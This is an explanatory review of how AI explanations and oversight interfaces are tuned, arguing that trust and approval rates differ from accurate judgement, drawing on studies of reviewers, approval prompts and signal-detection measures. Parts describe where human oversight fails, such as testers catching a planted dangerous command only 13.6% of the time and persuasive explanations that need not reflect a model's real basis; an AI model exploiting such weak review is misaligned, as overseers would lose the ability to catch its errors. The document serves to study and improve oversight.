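# Optimising AI explanations and oversight tools: user trust versus understanding

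## Explanations, oversight tools and the difference between trust and understanding

An AI explanation is anything a system shows with an output to indicate why it gave that output, such as a list of reasons, highlighted words in a document, an outline on an X-ray or a summary of the steps a model took. An oversight tool is an interface through which a person checks, approves, corrects or stops an AI system. The two overlap because a reviewer who has to approve an output often has little besides the explanation to judge it by.

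Designers develop explanations and oversight tools by testing a version on people, recording how they respond, and revising it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how studies of AI-assisted decisions measure success, reports that researchers have mostly recorded trust. Trust is easy to ask about, and designers have many ways to raise it. But a person can trust a system more without getting any better at telling its right outputs from its wrong ones. Whether a display tuned for trust also improves people's judgement is an empirical question, and the answer depends heavily on what the designers measured.

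### What people see

The simplest explanations accompany a single prediction. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gave online workers several common kinds. For book and beer reviews, the software showed whether it judged the review positive or negative, gave a confidence score, and highlighted the words that most influenced its verdict. For law-school admission questions, where highlighting conveys a logical step badly, participants read a short written argument for the suggested answer. Radiologists who screen mammograms see something similar to the review explanations. *ESR Essentials* (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025), a set of practice recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, reproduces the screen of one system, which outlines a suspicious area and scores how suspicious it is.

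Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, come with summaries of those steps. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, states that no setting returns the raw text of the steps, that a different model writes the summary, and that newer models omit the summary unless the developer asks for it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement. Anyone who reads such a summary is judging one model's account of another model's text. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) points out that a persuasive explanation need not reveal what an output was actually based on.

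AI summaries in search engines link to their sources so that readers can check them, but few readers do. Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they very rarely clicked the sources in Google's AI summaries (The Decoder, *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*).

Programmers who work with AI agents see approval prompts, in which the agent proposes a command and waits for a yes or a no. Passengers in Waymo's driverless taxis have a screen that shows the car's path in green, other vehicles as flat blue rectangles, and pedestrians in enough detail that their arms and legs move, according to Google Design's *Trusting Driverless Cars*, an interview with Waymo's head of user-experience research and design. When the car stops, a message gives the reason, such as "yielding to pedestrians". Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car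 experience* (2026) announces that a newer cabin has an optional Calm Mode that dims the screen and leaves only minimal trip information.

### Trust, reliance and understanding

The idea that trust should match what a machine can do comes from research on cockpits, ships and factories. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) drew that research together and gave the idea its standard form. It begins with examples of too much trust and too little. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Human-factors researchers call the first kind of failure misuse and the second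 disuse.

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, and it depends on more than trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it. Another may trust the controller only modestly but use it anyway, being even less confident of doing the job by hand. A trust rating, meaning a questionnaire score of how far someone says they trust a system, is therefore imperfect evidence of what that person will do.

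Lee and See use the word calibration for the match between trust and capability. Trust that exceeds capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short is distrust. A reviewer who knows that a system is right 70% of the time and trusts it to exactly that degree is perfectly calibrated, but still does not know which outputs are wrong. Lee and See describe two other properties that matter here: resolution, which is how finely trust tracks differences in capability, and specificity, which is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment or only to the system as a whole.

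*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) states that trust is appropriate when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Many things raise trust without meeting that condition. Lee and See cite a survey of more than 1,400 people in which the credibility of websites depended heavily on details such as response speed, a physical address and photographs of the organisation. Other studies in their review found that cool colours and a balanced layout induced trust, and that more realistic images in a target-detection aid led people to trust the aid and rely on it more. Lee and See's first recommendation to designers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust."

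For single outputs the vocabulary is simpler:

- Overreliance means accepting a wrong output that the person would have rejected, or got right, without the aid.
- Underreliance means rejecting an output that is right.
- Appropriate reliance means accepting outputs when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, reduces appropriate reliance to how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Trust ratings don't measure either rate. Raees and Papangelis started from 729 search results and kept only 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Twenty of these had novices as participants, so even the better evidence mostly concerns people with little experience of the task.

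Understanding is harder to define than trust. For oversight, the relevant sense is knowledge that people demonstrate by judging a model's outputs correctly, predicting what it will do with a new input, or finding its flaws. Calling an explanation clear does not demonstrate this knowledge. Research on automated vehicles suggests that trust and something close to understanding can change independently. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) reviews earlier work in which an augmented-reality overlay of what the car recognised improved people's awareness of the traffic situation without changing their trust, whereas a display of the car's planned path raised trust.

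### The tuning loop

The process by which designers arrive at a display has four parts:

1. A design: a particular version of an explanation or an oversight tool.
2. A response: a person uses it and accepts an output, rejects it, fills in a questionnaire or presses a thumbs-up button.
3. A score: someone turns the responses into a number.
4. A change: the designer keeps whatever raised the number, alters the rest, and starts again.

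A designer can optimise an explanation or oversight tool by hand. An algorithm can also propose designs and use people's ratings to choose the next one, which researchers call human-in-the-loop optimisation. Or a company can train a reward model, which learns from human judgements to score another model's outputs, and use the scores to train that other model.

Waymo's blue rectangles came out of an informal version of the loop. Early screens drew nearby cars from laser points, as they still do for pedestrians. Laser light reflects only off the surfaces that face the sensor, so the cars looked half-finished, almost like an error. The designers worried that riders would doubt how well the system understood its surroundings, so they used flat rectangles instead. There was a decent case for this, since the half-drawn cars suggested a fault that did not exist. But the change did not affect what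 the car detected, and the same worry would have led the designers to use rectangles even if detection had been poor.

If an oversight tool is scored by how often users approve, the score may not show how carefully they review what they approve. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, which might mean that the agent nearly always proposes something sensible. To find out how closely people were reading, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time. They were working in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, and Anthropic published the result to explain why an automated check was replacing the prompts, so the figure may be too low for programmers who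 are guarding their own systems. Even so, it is far lower than the 97% approval rate would suggest if approval were a sign of review. Claude Code users do not agree to everything, since they reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval.

### One hundred answers

An invented example illustrates the choice of score. An AI gives 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong, and a reviewer accepts or rejects each one. The reviewer judges correctly by accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.

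| Display | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | Total accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56 | 12 | 68 | 74 |
| Persuasive | 66 | 24 | 90 | 72 |
| Informative | 60 | 6 | 66 | 84 |
| None: accept everything | 70 | 30 | 100 | 70 |

If the designers score acceptance, they will choose the persuasive display and rank the informative one last, behind the plain version. The informative display comes first, by ten judgements, if they score correct judgements instead. With the persuasive display, the reviewer makes slightly fewer correct judgements than with the plain one, and only two more than someone who accepts everything without reading.

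If the reviewer still accepts every answer they accepted with the plain display, then of the answers they had rejected, the persuasive display leads them to accept 10 of the 14 right ones (71%) and 12 of the 18 wrong ones (67%). The display therefore increases acceptance almost equally for right and wrong answers. It raises the reviewer's acceptance bias, the general readiness to accept, but does not improve discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

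Real displays have produced both patterns. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Schiaffino and colleagues cite a mammography study in which radiologists with AI support found more of the cancers (86% against 83%) and cleared more of the healthy women (79% against 77%), with almost no change in reading time. Simply recalling more women, or fewer, could not have improved both figures. But the comparison was with radiologists who had no AI, so it does not separate the effect of the outlines and scores from the effect of having a second detector.

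Counting correct judgements also has a weakness, because the count depends on how good the AI is. Suppose the AI improves to 90 right answers in 100, and the reviewer accepts right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. The reviewer now makes about 87 correct judgements with the persuasive display and about 85 with the informative one, while accepting everything would give 90. However, the reviewer still accepts eight of the ten wrong answers with the persuasive display, compared with two with the informative one. Which display is better depends on how much harm accepting a wrong answer does compared with rejecting a right one.

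### Why designers want trust

Part of the case for trust is that a reviewer who keeps overruling a good system does harm, and people do overrule good systems. Dietvorst and colleagues showed in 2015 that people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes avoid it even when it demonstrably outperforms human judgement. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) cites both that finding and later work in which people preferred an algorithm's judgement to a human's, so the tendency is not universal.

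AI has clearly helped doctors in some medical studies but not in others. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference well within chance, although the model alone scored 92%. The physicians may have distrusted the model or asked it the wrong things, but their answers did not reflect much of what it could do. In colonoscopy, by contrast, computer-aided detection raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%. A doctor who ignored the software's markings would have missed that gain.

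Underreliance can also be the more common error. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered quiz questions with two AI systems to consult. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to take correct help, and they switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. But more trust across the board would not have helped much. When one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct advice 64.5% of the time, and when both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct one more than 10% of the time. In both situations, the teams mistakenly took agreement as a sign of truth.

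Unlike all of these reviewers, a passenger in a driverless car has no series of outputs to accept or reject and almost no driving decisions to make. Waymo (2019) says it aims for every rider to trust the technology and feel comfortable throughout the journey, and comfort is a reasonable thing for a passenger to want for its own sake. On Lee and See's account, trust is also useful wherever a complete understanding of the machine is impractical, as it surely is for a taxi passenger. The passenger's one real decision is whether to get in. Whether that is a good decision depends on how safely the car drives, which no change to the screen affects.

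## What trust and perceived-safety ratings capture

Researchers nearly always measure trust with questionnaires. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, cite an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI do so. Respondents read a statement such as "I can trust the system" and pick a number, and the researcher averages the numbers. Some studies make do with a single statement, according to *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, a systematic review of how researchers evaluate explanations with people. Ratings of safety, satisfaction and effort work in much the same way. The main questionnaires are:

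| Questionnaire | What respondents rate | Response scale |
|---|---|---|
| Jian trust scale | "The system is dependable"; "The system is deceptive" | 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely) |
| Körber's trust-in-automation questionnaire | "I can rely on the system"; "The developers are trustworthy" | 1 to 5 |
| Perceived safety (Faas and colleagues) | Word pairs such as unsafe/safe and anxious/relaxed | −3 to +3 |
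| Perceived safety (Godspeed, for robots) | Word pairs such as agitated/calm | 1 to 5 |
| Explanation satisfaction (Hoffman and colleagues) | Whether an explanation is satisfying, complete and detailed enough | 1 to 5 |
| NASA-TLX | How demanding a task was | 20 steps, low to high |

### Trust and distrust

Trust questionnaires can measure several different things. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, distinguish a person's general readiness to trust, their opinion of how capable and well-intentioned a particular system is, and trust itself, which is the willingness to depend on that system. They find that researchers often conflate these, and that newcomers to the field tend to write their own questions without validating them.

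In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used trust scale. They grouped words that people linked with trust in machines and derived twelve statements, seven expressing trust and five expressing distrust. In their data, the two sets had an almost perfect negative correlation (about −0.95), so they treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single dimension. Some researchers therefore reverse the scores for the five distrust statements and average all twelve.

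Scharowski and colleagues tested trust and distrust ratings with 1,485 Americans, who each watched two short videos. One showed a car that either drove safely through a city or seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. The other showed a chatbot that either answered easy questions correctly or made errors such as calling the sky brown. Trust scores clearly separated good systems from bad ones. The good chatbot averaged 4.57 and the bad one 2.00, and the figures for the cars were similar. But trust and distrust correlated at only −0.70, and a statistical model that treated them as separate dimensions fitted the answers better than a model with one dimension, although it still missed one of the researchers' own thresholds for a good fit. They advise reporting separate trust and distrust scores and never combining them.

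A combined score can hide a useful difference. Scharowski and colleagues describe someone who trusts a chatbot to write poems but always double-checks its scientific references. This person's average score across all twelve items would be near the middle, close to that of someone who has never used a chatbot and has no opinion. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of the literature, objects to reverse scoring for much the same reason. The separate distrust dimension could still be an artefact of wording, since all five distrust statements are negative and people sometimes misread negative statements.

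McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, found the same two groups of items but drew a different conclusion. They argue that answers to the twelve statements correlate closely enough for the average to be a sound measure. They also produced a three-item version for use during a task, which asks respondents how confident they are in the assistant, how far they can trust it and how reliable they find it. This version has no distrust items, so it cannot identify people who rely on a system while monitoring it closely. The distrust items are arguably more useful than the trust items for assessing someone whose job is to catch wrong outputs.

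Both validation studies made the quality of the system obvious to participants. McGrath and colleagues described it in writing. In one scenario, an assistant had previously recommended a phone plan that turned out to have poor reception. Trust ratings fell, as they should. But neither study required participants to work out for themselves whether an output was correct, as most people who review AI output must. The studies therefore show that the scale detects failures people know about. They did not test whether trust also falls when a system fails in ways people haven't noticed, and there is little reason to expect that it would.

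Körber's questionnaire has 19 statements in six groups: the system's competence, its understandability and predictability, the developers' intentions, familiarity, the respondent's propensity to trust, and trust itself. Someone with a completely mistaken theory of the system could still agree with one of the statements, "I was able to understand why things happened." HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), an expert review, gives the questionnaire 62% on a checklist of good practice. One failing it lists is that the final statements do not capture Körber's own definition of trust, a willingness to be vulnerable to the system's actions. According to the database's entry on the Jian scale, Jian and colleagues tested single words but published full statements. They did not report how they turned the words into statements, or any test of reliability or validity.

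Newer scales divide trust differently again. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025) separates a cognitive factor from an emotional one. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) uses four factors: emotional trust, trust in competence, trust in benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) found that the items on an 11-item scale fell into two groups, one about human-like qualities such as benevolence and one about whether the system works. All three papers report acceptable or better internal consistency, which means that people who agree with one statement in a group tend to agree with the others, but not that their beliefs about the system are correct.

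Ratings also depend on who gives them. In the first two of McGrath and colleagues' studies, people's general tendency to trust machines correlated with their trust in a well-behaved system (correlations of 0.41 to 0.67). When two groups of users rate two displays differently, some of the gap may come from differences between the users, especially if the groups are small.

### Feeling safe

Faas and colleagues measure perceived safety with four pairs of words: anxious or relaxed, agitated or calm, unsafe or safe, and timid or confident. The perceived-safety part of Godspeed, a set of questionnaires that Bartneck and colleagues wrote for robots, uses three pairs, two of them almost the same as pairs used by Faas and colleagues. All the pairs except unsafe/safe describe a person's mood.

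Engineers define a robot's safety in terms of injury. Haddadin and Croft, for example, require that a person suffer no more than mild contusions in the worst case. Mood ratings can't establish whether a robot meets that standard, because someone who missed a hazard may be just as relaxed as someone who looked carefully and found none. Akalin, Kristoffersson and Loutfi (2021), in *Do you feel safe with your robot?*, supplement questionnaires with physiological signals and facial expressions. These avoid the problem that people may misreport their feelings, but they still measure the person rather than the robot's behaviour.

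The ratings can detect unease. In a parking-lot experiment, 24 pedestrians felt less safe near an automated vehicle than near an ordinary car, and felt safer when the automated vehicle had an interface that communicated with them. The interface may well have given them accurate information about the vehicle, but a merely reassuring one could also have raised the rating.

People also feel unsafe in places with few accidents. ESRI, an Irish research institute, gives the example of London's bus-stop islands, where a cycle track runs between the pavement and the bus stop. Collisions between cyclists and pedestrians are rarer there than on the wider network, yet many older and disabled people consider the islands unsafe. The islands could be unsafe for them even if the average risk is low, because a blind pedestrian cannot see a bicycle coming, and the collision figures leave out anyone who has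 stopped using the bus.

### Satisfaction and effort

The explanation satisfaction scale comes from a set of measures that Hoffman and colleagues proposed in 2018. They proposed separate tasks to test understanding, such as predicting what the AI will do with a new case. *GANterfactual*, a study of explanations for an AI that looks for pneumonia in X-rays, used both kinds of measure. Participants rated their satisfaction, predicted the AI's verdict on particular images, and described what they thought it paid attention to. Satisfaction ratings can show that an explanation is confusing or too long, but not whether the reader has correctly understood how the AI works.

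NASA-TLX is a general measure of workload. In its full form, people rate mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. A high score can show that a review screen is too demanding. A low score is harder to interpret, because reviewers find the work easy both when the screen helps them spot errors and when they approve everything without looking.

### When ratings and decisions come apart

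Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested whether the explanation people rate higher is also the one that leads to better decisions. Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals and judged whether each meal's fat content exceeded a certain percentage. The researchers simulated an AI that was wrong on a quarter of the photographs. It gave what they called inductive explanations, which showed four meals the AI considered similar, and deductive explanations, which listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

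In the first experiment, 183 people knew the true fat content and guessed what the AI would answer. Researchers often use guessing tasks like this in place of real decisions, assuming that someone who can predict an AI understands it. In the second experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 had the AI's recommendations with both kinds of explanation, 19 had recommendations only, and 18 had no AI.

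| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| *Guessing the AI's answer* | | |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Correct guesses | 64% | 64% |
| *Making the decision* | | |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

When people made real decisions, they trusted the AI more if it explained its recommendations with a list of ingredients rather than with similar meals, and 63% preferred the list. But they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with the list, so a designer who went by trust or preference would have chosen the worse explanation for catching errors. Accuracy on the guessing task did not differ between the two explanations, and neither did people's ratings of how well they understood the recommendations. In the guessing experiment, people preferred the similar meals, but that preference was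 an unreliable guide because it reversed when the task changed.

The result on errors rests on few cases. Each person saw about three wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation, so the gap is roughly half a mistake per person. However, Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

Ratings and performance did agree on a cruder comparison, between seeing explanations and seeing only recommendations. People who saw explanations trusted the AI more (3.56 against 3.17) and were more accurate (74% against 68%), but they could have scored 75% by accepting every recommendation.

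The researchers then asked 11 people to think aloud while making the same decisions. Eight preferred the similar meals, as in the guessing experiment. Talking through each decision probably made them study the explanations more closely. If so, a designer who collects opinions from people paying close attention in a laboratory may learn little about what hurried users would prefer, and even less about what would help them.

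Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, found a similar gap when people had to judge whether an AI agent had improved. The 280 participants watched an agent move around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava, and corrected its moves. After each of five rounds, the software proposed replacing the agent with whichever of several pre-trained versions best matched their corrections. In a group that received every update automatically, 65% of updates improved the agent's average score over 18 boards.

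The other three groups saw the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. One group saw them on the board where they had just given feedback, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the two versions' scores differed most. Satisfaction with the demonstrations was similar, at 4.98 for the feedback board, 4.90 for the largest difference and 4.61 for the random board, with no statistically significant differences. When asked whether the demonstration helped them see the effect of their feedback, people rated the feedback board highest.

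Their decisions differed far more. When an update had made the agent worse overall, people who saw the largest difference correctly kept the old version 72.7% of the time. People who saw the same board did so only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. They had seen the agent now do what they wanted on one board and assumed it had improved in general.

At the end, participants chose whether to play a round for a cash bonus themselves or let the agent play it. Those who had seen the largest differences chose the agent most often, although their lead was statistically significant only over the random-board group. The largest-difference group was also the only one in which people who chose the agent had clearly better agents than people who did not, which is better evidence of good judgement than a high rate of delegation. The method would be hard to copy outside a game because the researchers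 used the game's true scoring rule to find the board with the largest difference. A designer who can already score both versions that well has less need for a user's opinion.

Ratings can also conflict with each other. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studied a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, both of which choose actions based on explicit beliefs, goals and preferences. Full explanations listed every belief, goal and preference relevant to an action, while contrastive explanations included only those that explained why the agent chose that action over a particular alternative. The analysis covered 104 people, who saw full explanations, contrastive explanations or none.

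Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones, with medians of 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone, on a five-point scale. But when participants compared the two side by side in six scenarios, they preferred the contrastive explanation in two, the full one in two and neither in the other two. Median trust was slightly lower with full explanations than with no explanation, but that difference could easily be due to chance. In two scenarios, people given full explanations were significantly less confident that the system had done the right thing than people given none. These were the same two scenarios in which participants preferred the full explanation.

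Because the systems in the experiment were trustworthy, Winikoff treats higher trust as a sign that an explanation is effective. That is reasonable, but no participant had to tell good behaviour from bad, so the experiment cannot show which explanation would help with that. The experiment also gives reason to doubt single-question measures of trust. Winikoff excluded 27 of the 131 people who passed the attention checks because their answers to a one-line trust question and a longer trust questionnaire differed by at least two points out of ten.

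### What the ratings are good for

The best defence of trust ratings is that they predict whether people will use a system. In McGrath and colleagues' first two studies, statistical models that included trust scores explained at least 70% of the variation in people's intention to use a self-driving car, a virtual assistant and other applications. That figure probably overstates how well the scale predicts intention, since participants answered the intention questions straight after the trust questions and about the same imaginary system. McGrath and colleagues also acknowledge that people do not always act on their intentions. In a driving simulator, however, scores on Körber's trust questionnaire predicted how much people relied on the automation and how they monitored it with their eyes.

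In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, trust correlated with how often people used generative AI (0.44) and with their self-reported tendency towards addiction to it (0.38), so heavier use is not always a benefit. These correlations don't show that trust increases use, since people may come to trust what they already use.

Designers can therefore use ratings to see when people are about to reject something useful. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* used trust and perceived safety as targets for an optimiser. It cites a survey in which 75% of respondents were at least slightly concerned that automated vehicles might fail in unexpected situations. If the vehicles are safer than human drivers, that worry will lead to avoidable deaths, and a designer has good reason to reduce it. If they are not,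 the worry is sensible. The ratings look the same in both cases, so the designer needs crash data to tell which is true.

Feeling unsafe is also a harm in itself. Fear of crime or traffic appears to restrict how freely children can walk around some large cities, and someone who dreads a bus stop may stay at home however few collisions happen there. A designer who wants to know about this distress should ask people how they feel, because a test of how accurately they judge the danger would not measure it.

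## How to test whether people's judgements become more accurate

Researchers can test whether a display improves people's judgement by showing participants outputs that the researchers already know to be right or wrong, and counting how often participants judge them correctly. Small choices in the test's design can determine which display scores best.

### Running the test

A sound test goes roughly as follows:

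1. Choose tasks with known answers and collect the AI's outputs on them.
2. Make a substantial share of the outputs wrong, often half.
3. Assign people to displays at random, and show one group the outputs with no explanation.
4. Measure how often the AI is right by itself and how often people are right without it.
5. Pay people for judging correctly.
6. Let people say that they don't know.
7. Recruit enough people, and show them enough outputs, to measure their responses to right and wrong outputs separately.

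Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) followed much of this procedure in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave people eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an AI's answer, and asked whether each answer was correct. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but rarely solve the problem themselves. People who can solve a problem don't need an explanation to check the answer, so testing them would reveal little about the explanation.

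Each of the five groups had 25 people. Everyone judged four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned $3 plus 25 cents for every correct judgement. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, so no group could do better on those by getting easier ones. The other four came at random from a larger set, so the results depended less on a few hand-picked problems.

The study was too small to reliably detect differences of the size it observed. Each group had 25 people who each judged four wrong answers, giving 100 such judgements per group. Even if all of these were independent, two groups' acceptance rates would have to differ by about 14 percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The largest difference between an explanation group and the group without explanations was about seven points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size, researchers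 would need roughly 800 judgements of wrong answers per group.

### Why the AI has to be wrong often

Palod and colleagues made half of the AI's answers wrong because people who trust a nearly perfect AI are right most of the time, whether or not they evaluate its answers. With an AI like that, every explanation appears to work well.

The opening section's invented reviewer made slightly more correct judgements with the persuasive display than with the others once the AI gave 90 right answers in 100. If the AI gave 98 right answers and the acceptance rates stayed the same, the reviewer would make about 93 correct judgements with the persuasive display, 86 with the informative one and 80 with the plain one.

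Making half the outputs wrong may make people more suspicious than they would be if they met one error a week. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used software that detects fake hotel reviews with 86% accuracy, but chose reviews on which it was right only half the time. In Anthropic's test of approval prompts, each tester met only one planted danger, which was closer to ordinary use but meant that the test needed over a thousand testers.

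A reasonable compromise is to measure how often people accept correct and incorrect outputs in a sample with many errors, then use those rates to calculate how accurate their judgements would be at the error rate expected in use. This assumes that the acceptance rates would be the same in both settings, which researchers can check with a smaller test at the realistic error rate.

### Discrimination and acceptance bias

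The basic results are the hit rate (H), which is the share of correct outputs that people accept, and the false-alarm rate (F), which is the share of wrong outputs that they accept.

A single score that combines how often people follow right advice with how often they override wrong advice can mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on whether people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. People overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), so the higher score is not evidence that they got better at spotting errors.

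Many studies report figures that don't separate responses to right advice from responses to wrong advice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched answers after seeing its advice.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out signals from noise, converts H and F into one measure of discrimination and another of acceptance bias. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the standard formulas:

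d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The theory assumes that each output gives the reviewer some impression of how likely it is to be correct. It also assumes that these impressions form two bell curves, with the curve for wrong outputs lower on the scale than the curve for correct ones, and that the reviewer accepts every output whose impression is above some threshold.

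Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the two curves. It is 0 for someone who accepts right and wrong outputs equally often. Acceptance bias, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. It is negative for someone who leans towards accepting and positive for someone who leans towards rejecting.

For the invented reviewer, the measures come out like this:

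| Display | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 40% | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| Persuasive | 94% | 80% | 0.74 | −1.21 |
| Informative | 86% | 20% | 1.91 | −0.11 |

The persuasive display was only two correct judgements behind the plain one, but its d′ is about a third lower.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with a person's own answer, people adopted the AI's answer, on average, 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, so people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and leaned towards ignoring advice. These values cover only disagreements, so they are not directly comparable with those in the table, which also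 covers cases where the reviewer and the AI would have agreed anyway.

The formulas break down when someone accepts all of the right outputs or none of the wrong ones, because z(100%) and z(0%) are infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of trials. A person who accepts four right outputs out of four then gets an H of 90% (z = 1.28), while one who accepts 40 out of 40 gets 98.8% (z = 2.25). The correction can therefore strongly affect d′ when each person judges only a few outputs. Researchers who doubt the bell curves can use A′ and B″, two measures in *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) that do not assume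 them.

### When one error costs more than the other

Counting correct judgements treats both kinds of error as equally bad, but they rarely are. Suppose accepting a wrong answer carries a penalty of 5 and rejecting a right one a penalty of 1. With the plain display, the reviewer accepts 12 wrong answers and rejects 14 right ones, for a total penalty of 12 × 5 + 14 = 74. The total is 124 with the persuasive display and 40 with the informative one.

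The three displays stay in the same order, but the persuasive one is now far behind instead of two judgements behind. Rejecting all 100 answers would give only 30 correct judgements, but the total penalty would be 70, which is lower than for reviewing them with the plain display. With these penalties, an answer is worth accepting only if its chance of being right is above five in six, or 83%. The reviewer's accepted answers are right 82% of the time with the plain display and 91% with the informative one.

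Giving some errors more weight than others also changes the result when the AI is more accurate. If the AI gets 90 answers in 100 right, the persuasive display does slightly better than the informative one when all errors count equally. With unequal weights it does worse, with a weighted error total of about 45 compared with about 23 for the informative display.

Some of the cost comes from a badly placed threshold, which training or instructions might correct. If the bell-curve model holds, the best value of c in the original example is ln(5 × 30/70) / d′. Using this more cautious threshold would reduce the cost to about 55 with the plain display, 64 with the persuasive one and 33 with the informative one, but it wouldn't make up for poor discrimination.

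The best threshold also depends on how accurate people are without the AI. Berger and colleagues found that when people and the AI are about equally accurate, people do best with no bias towards accepting or rejecting its advice. They should lean towards accepting the advice when the AI is more accurate than they are, and towards rejecting it when the AI is less accurate.

### Answers before and after advice

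H and F have a blind spot. If a person accepts a right output, they may have recognised that it was right, or the AI may simply have given the answer they already had in mind. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to answer once before they see the advice and again afterwards. They set aside the cases where the first answer and the advice agree, and calculate two ratios from the rest:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases where the person starts out wrong and the AI is right, the share in which the person switches to the right answer.
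- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases where the person starts out right and the AI is wrong, the share in which the person keeps the right answer.

A perfect advice-taker would score 100% on both. A RAIR below 100% indicates underreliance, and an RSR below 100% indicates overreliance.

Schemmer and colleagues measured the ratios with 199 people who classified 16 hotel reviews as genuine or fake, earning 12 cents per correct decision. Without explanations, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%. When the software highlighted the words that had influenced it, RAIR rose to 38.9% and RSR barely changed, at 69.5%. The rise in RAIR was of borderline statistical significance.

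People in the group without explanations kept their own answer 72% of the time when the advice was wrong and 70% of the time when it was right, which suggests they could barely tell wrong advice from right. Treating RAIR as H and 100% minus RSR as F gives a d′ of about 0.04 for this group and about 0.23 for the group shown highlighted words, which is better but still low. The researchers took the high RSR in the group without explanations as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But a stubborn person can have a high RSR without being able to recognise an error, so the ratio means little unless researchers report RAIR beside it.

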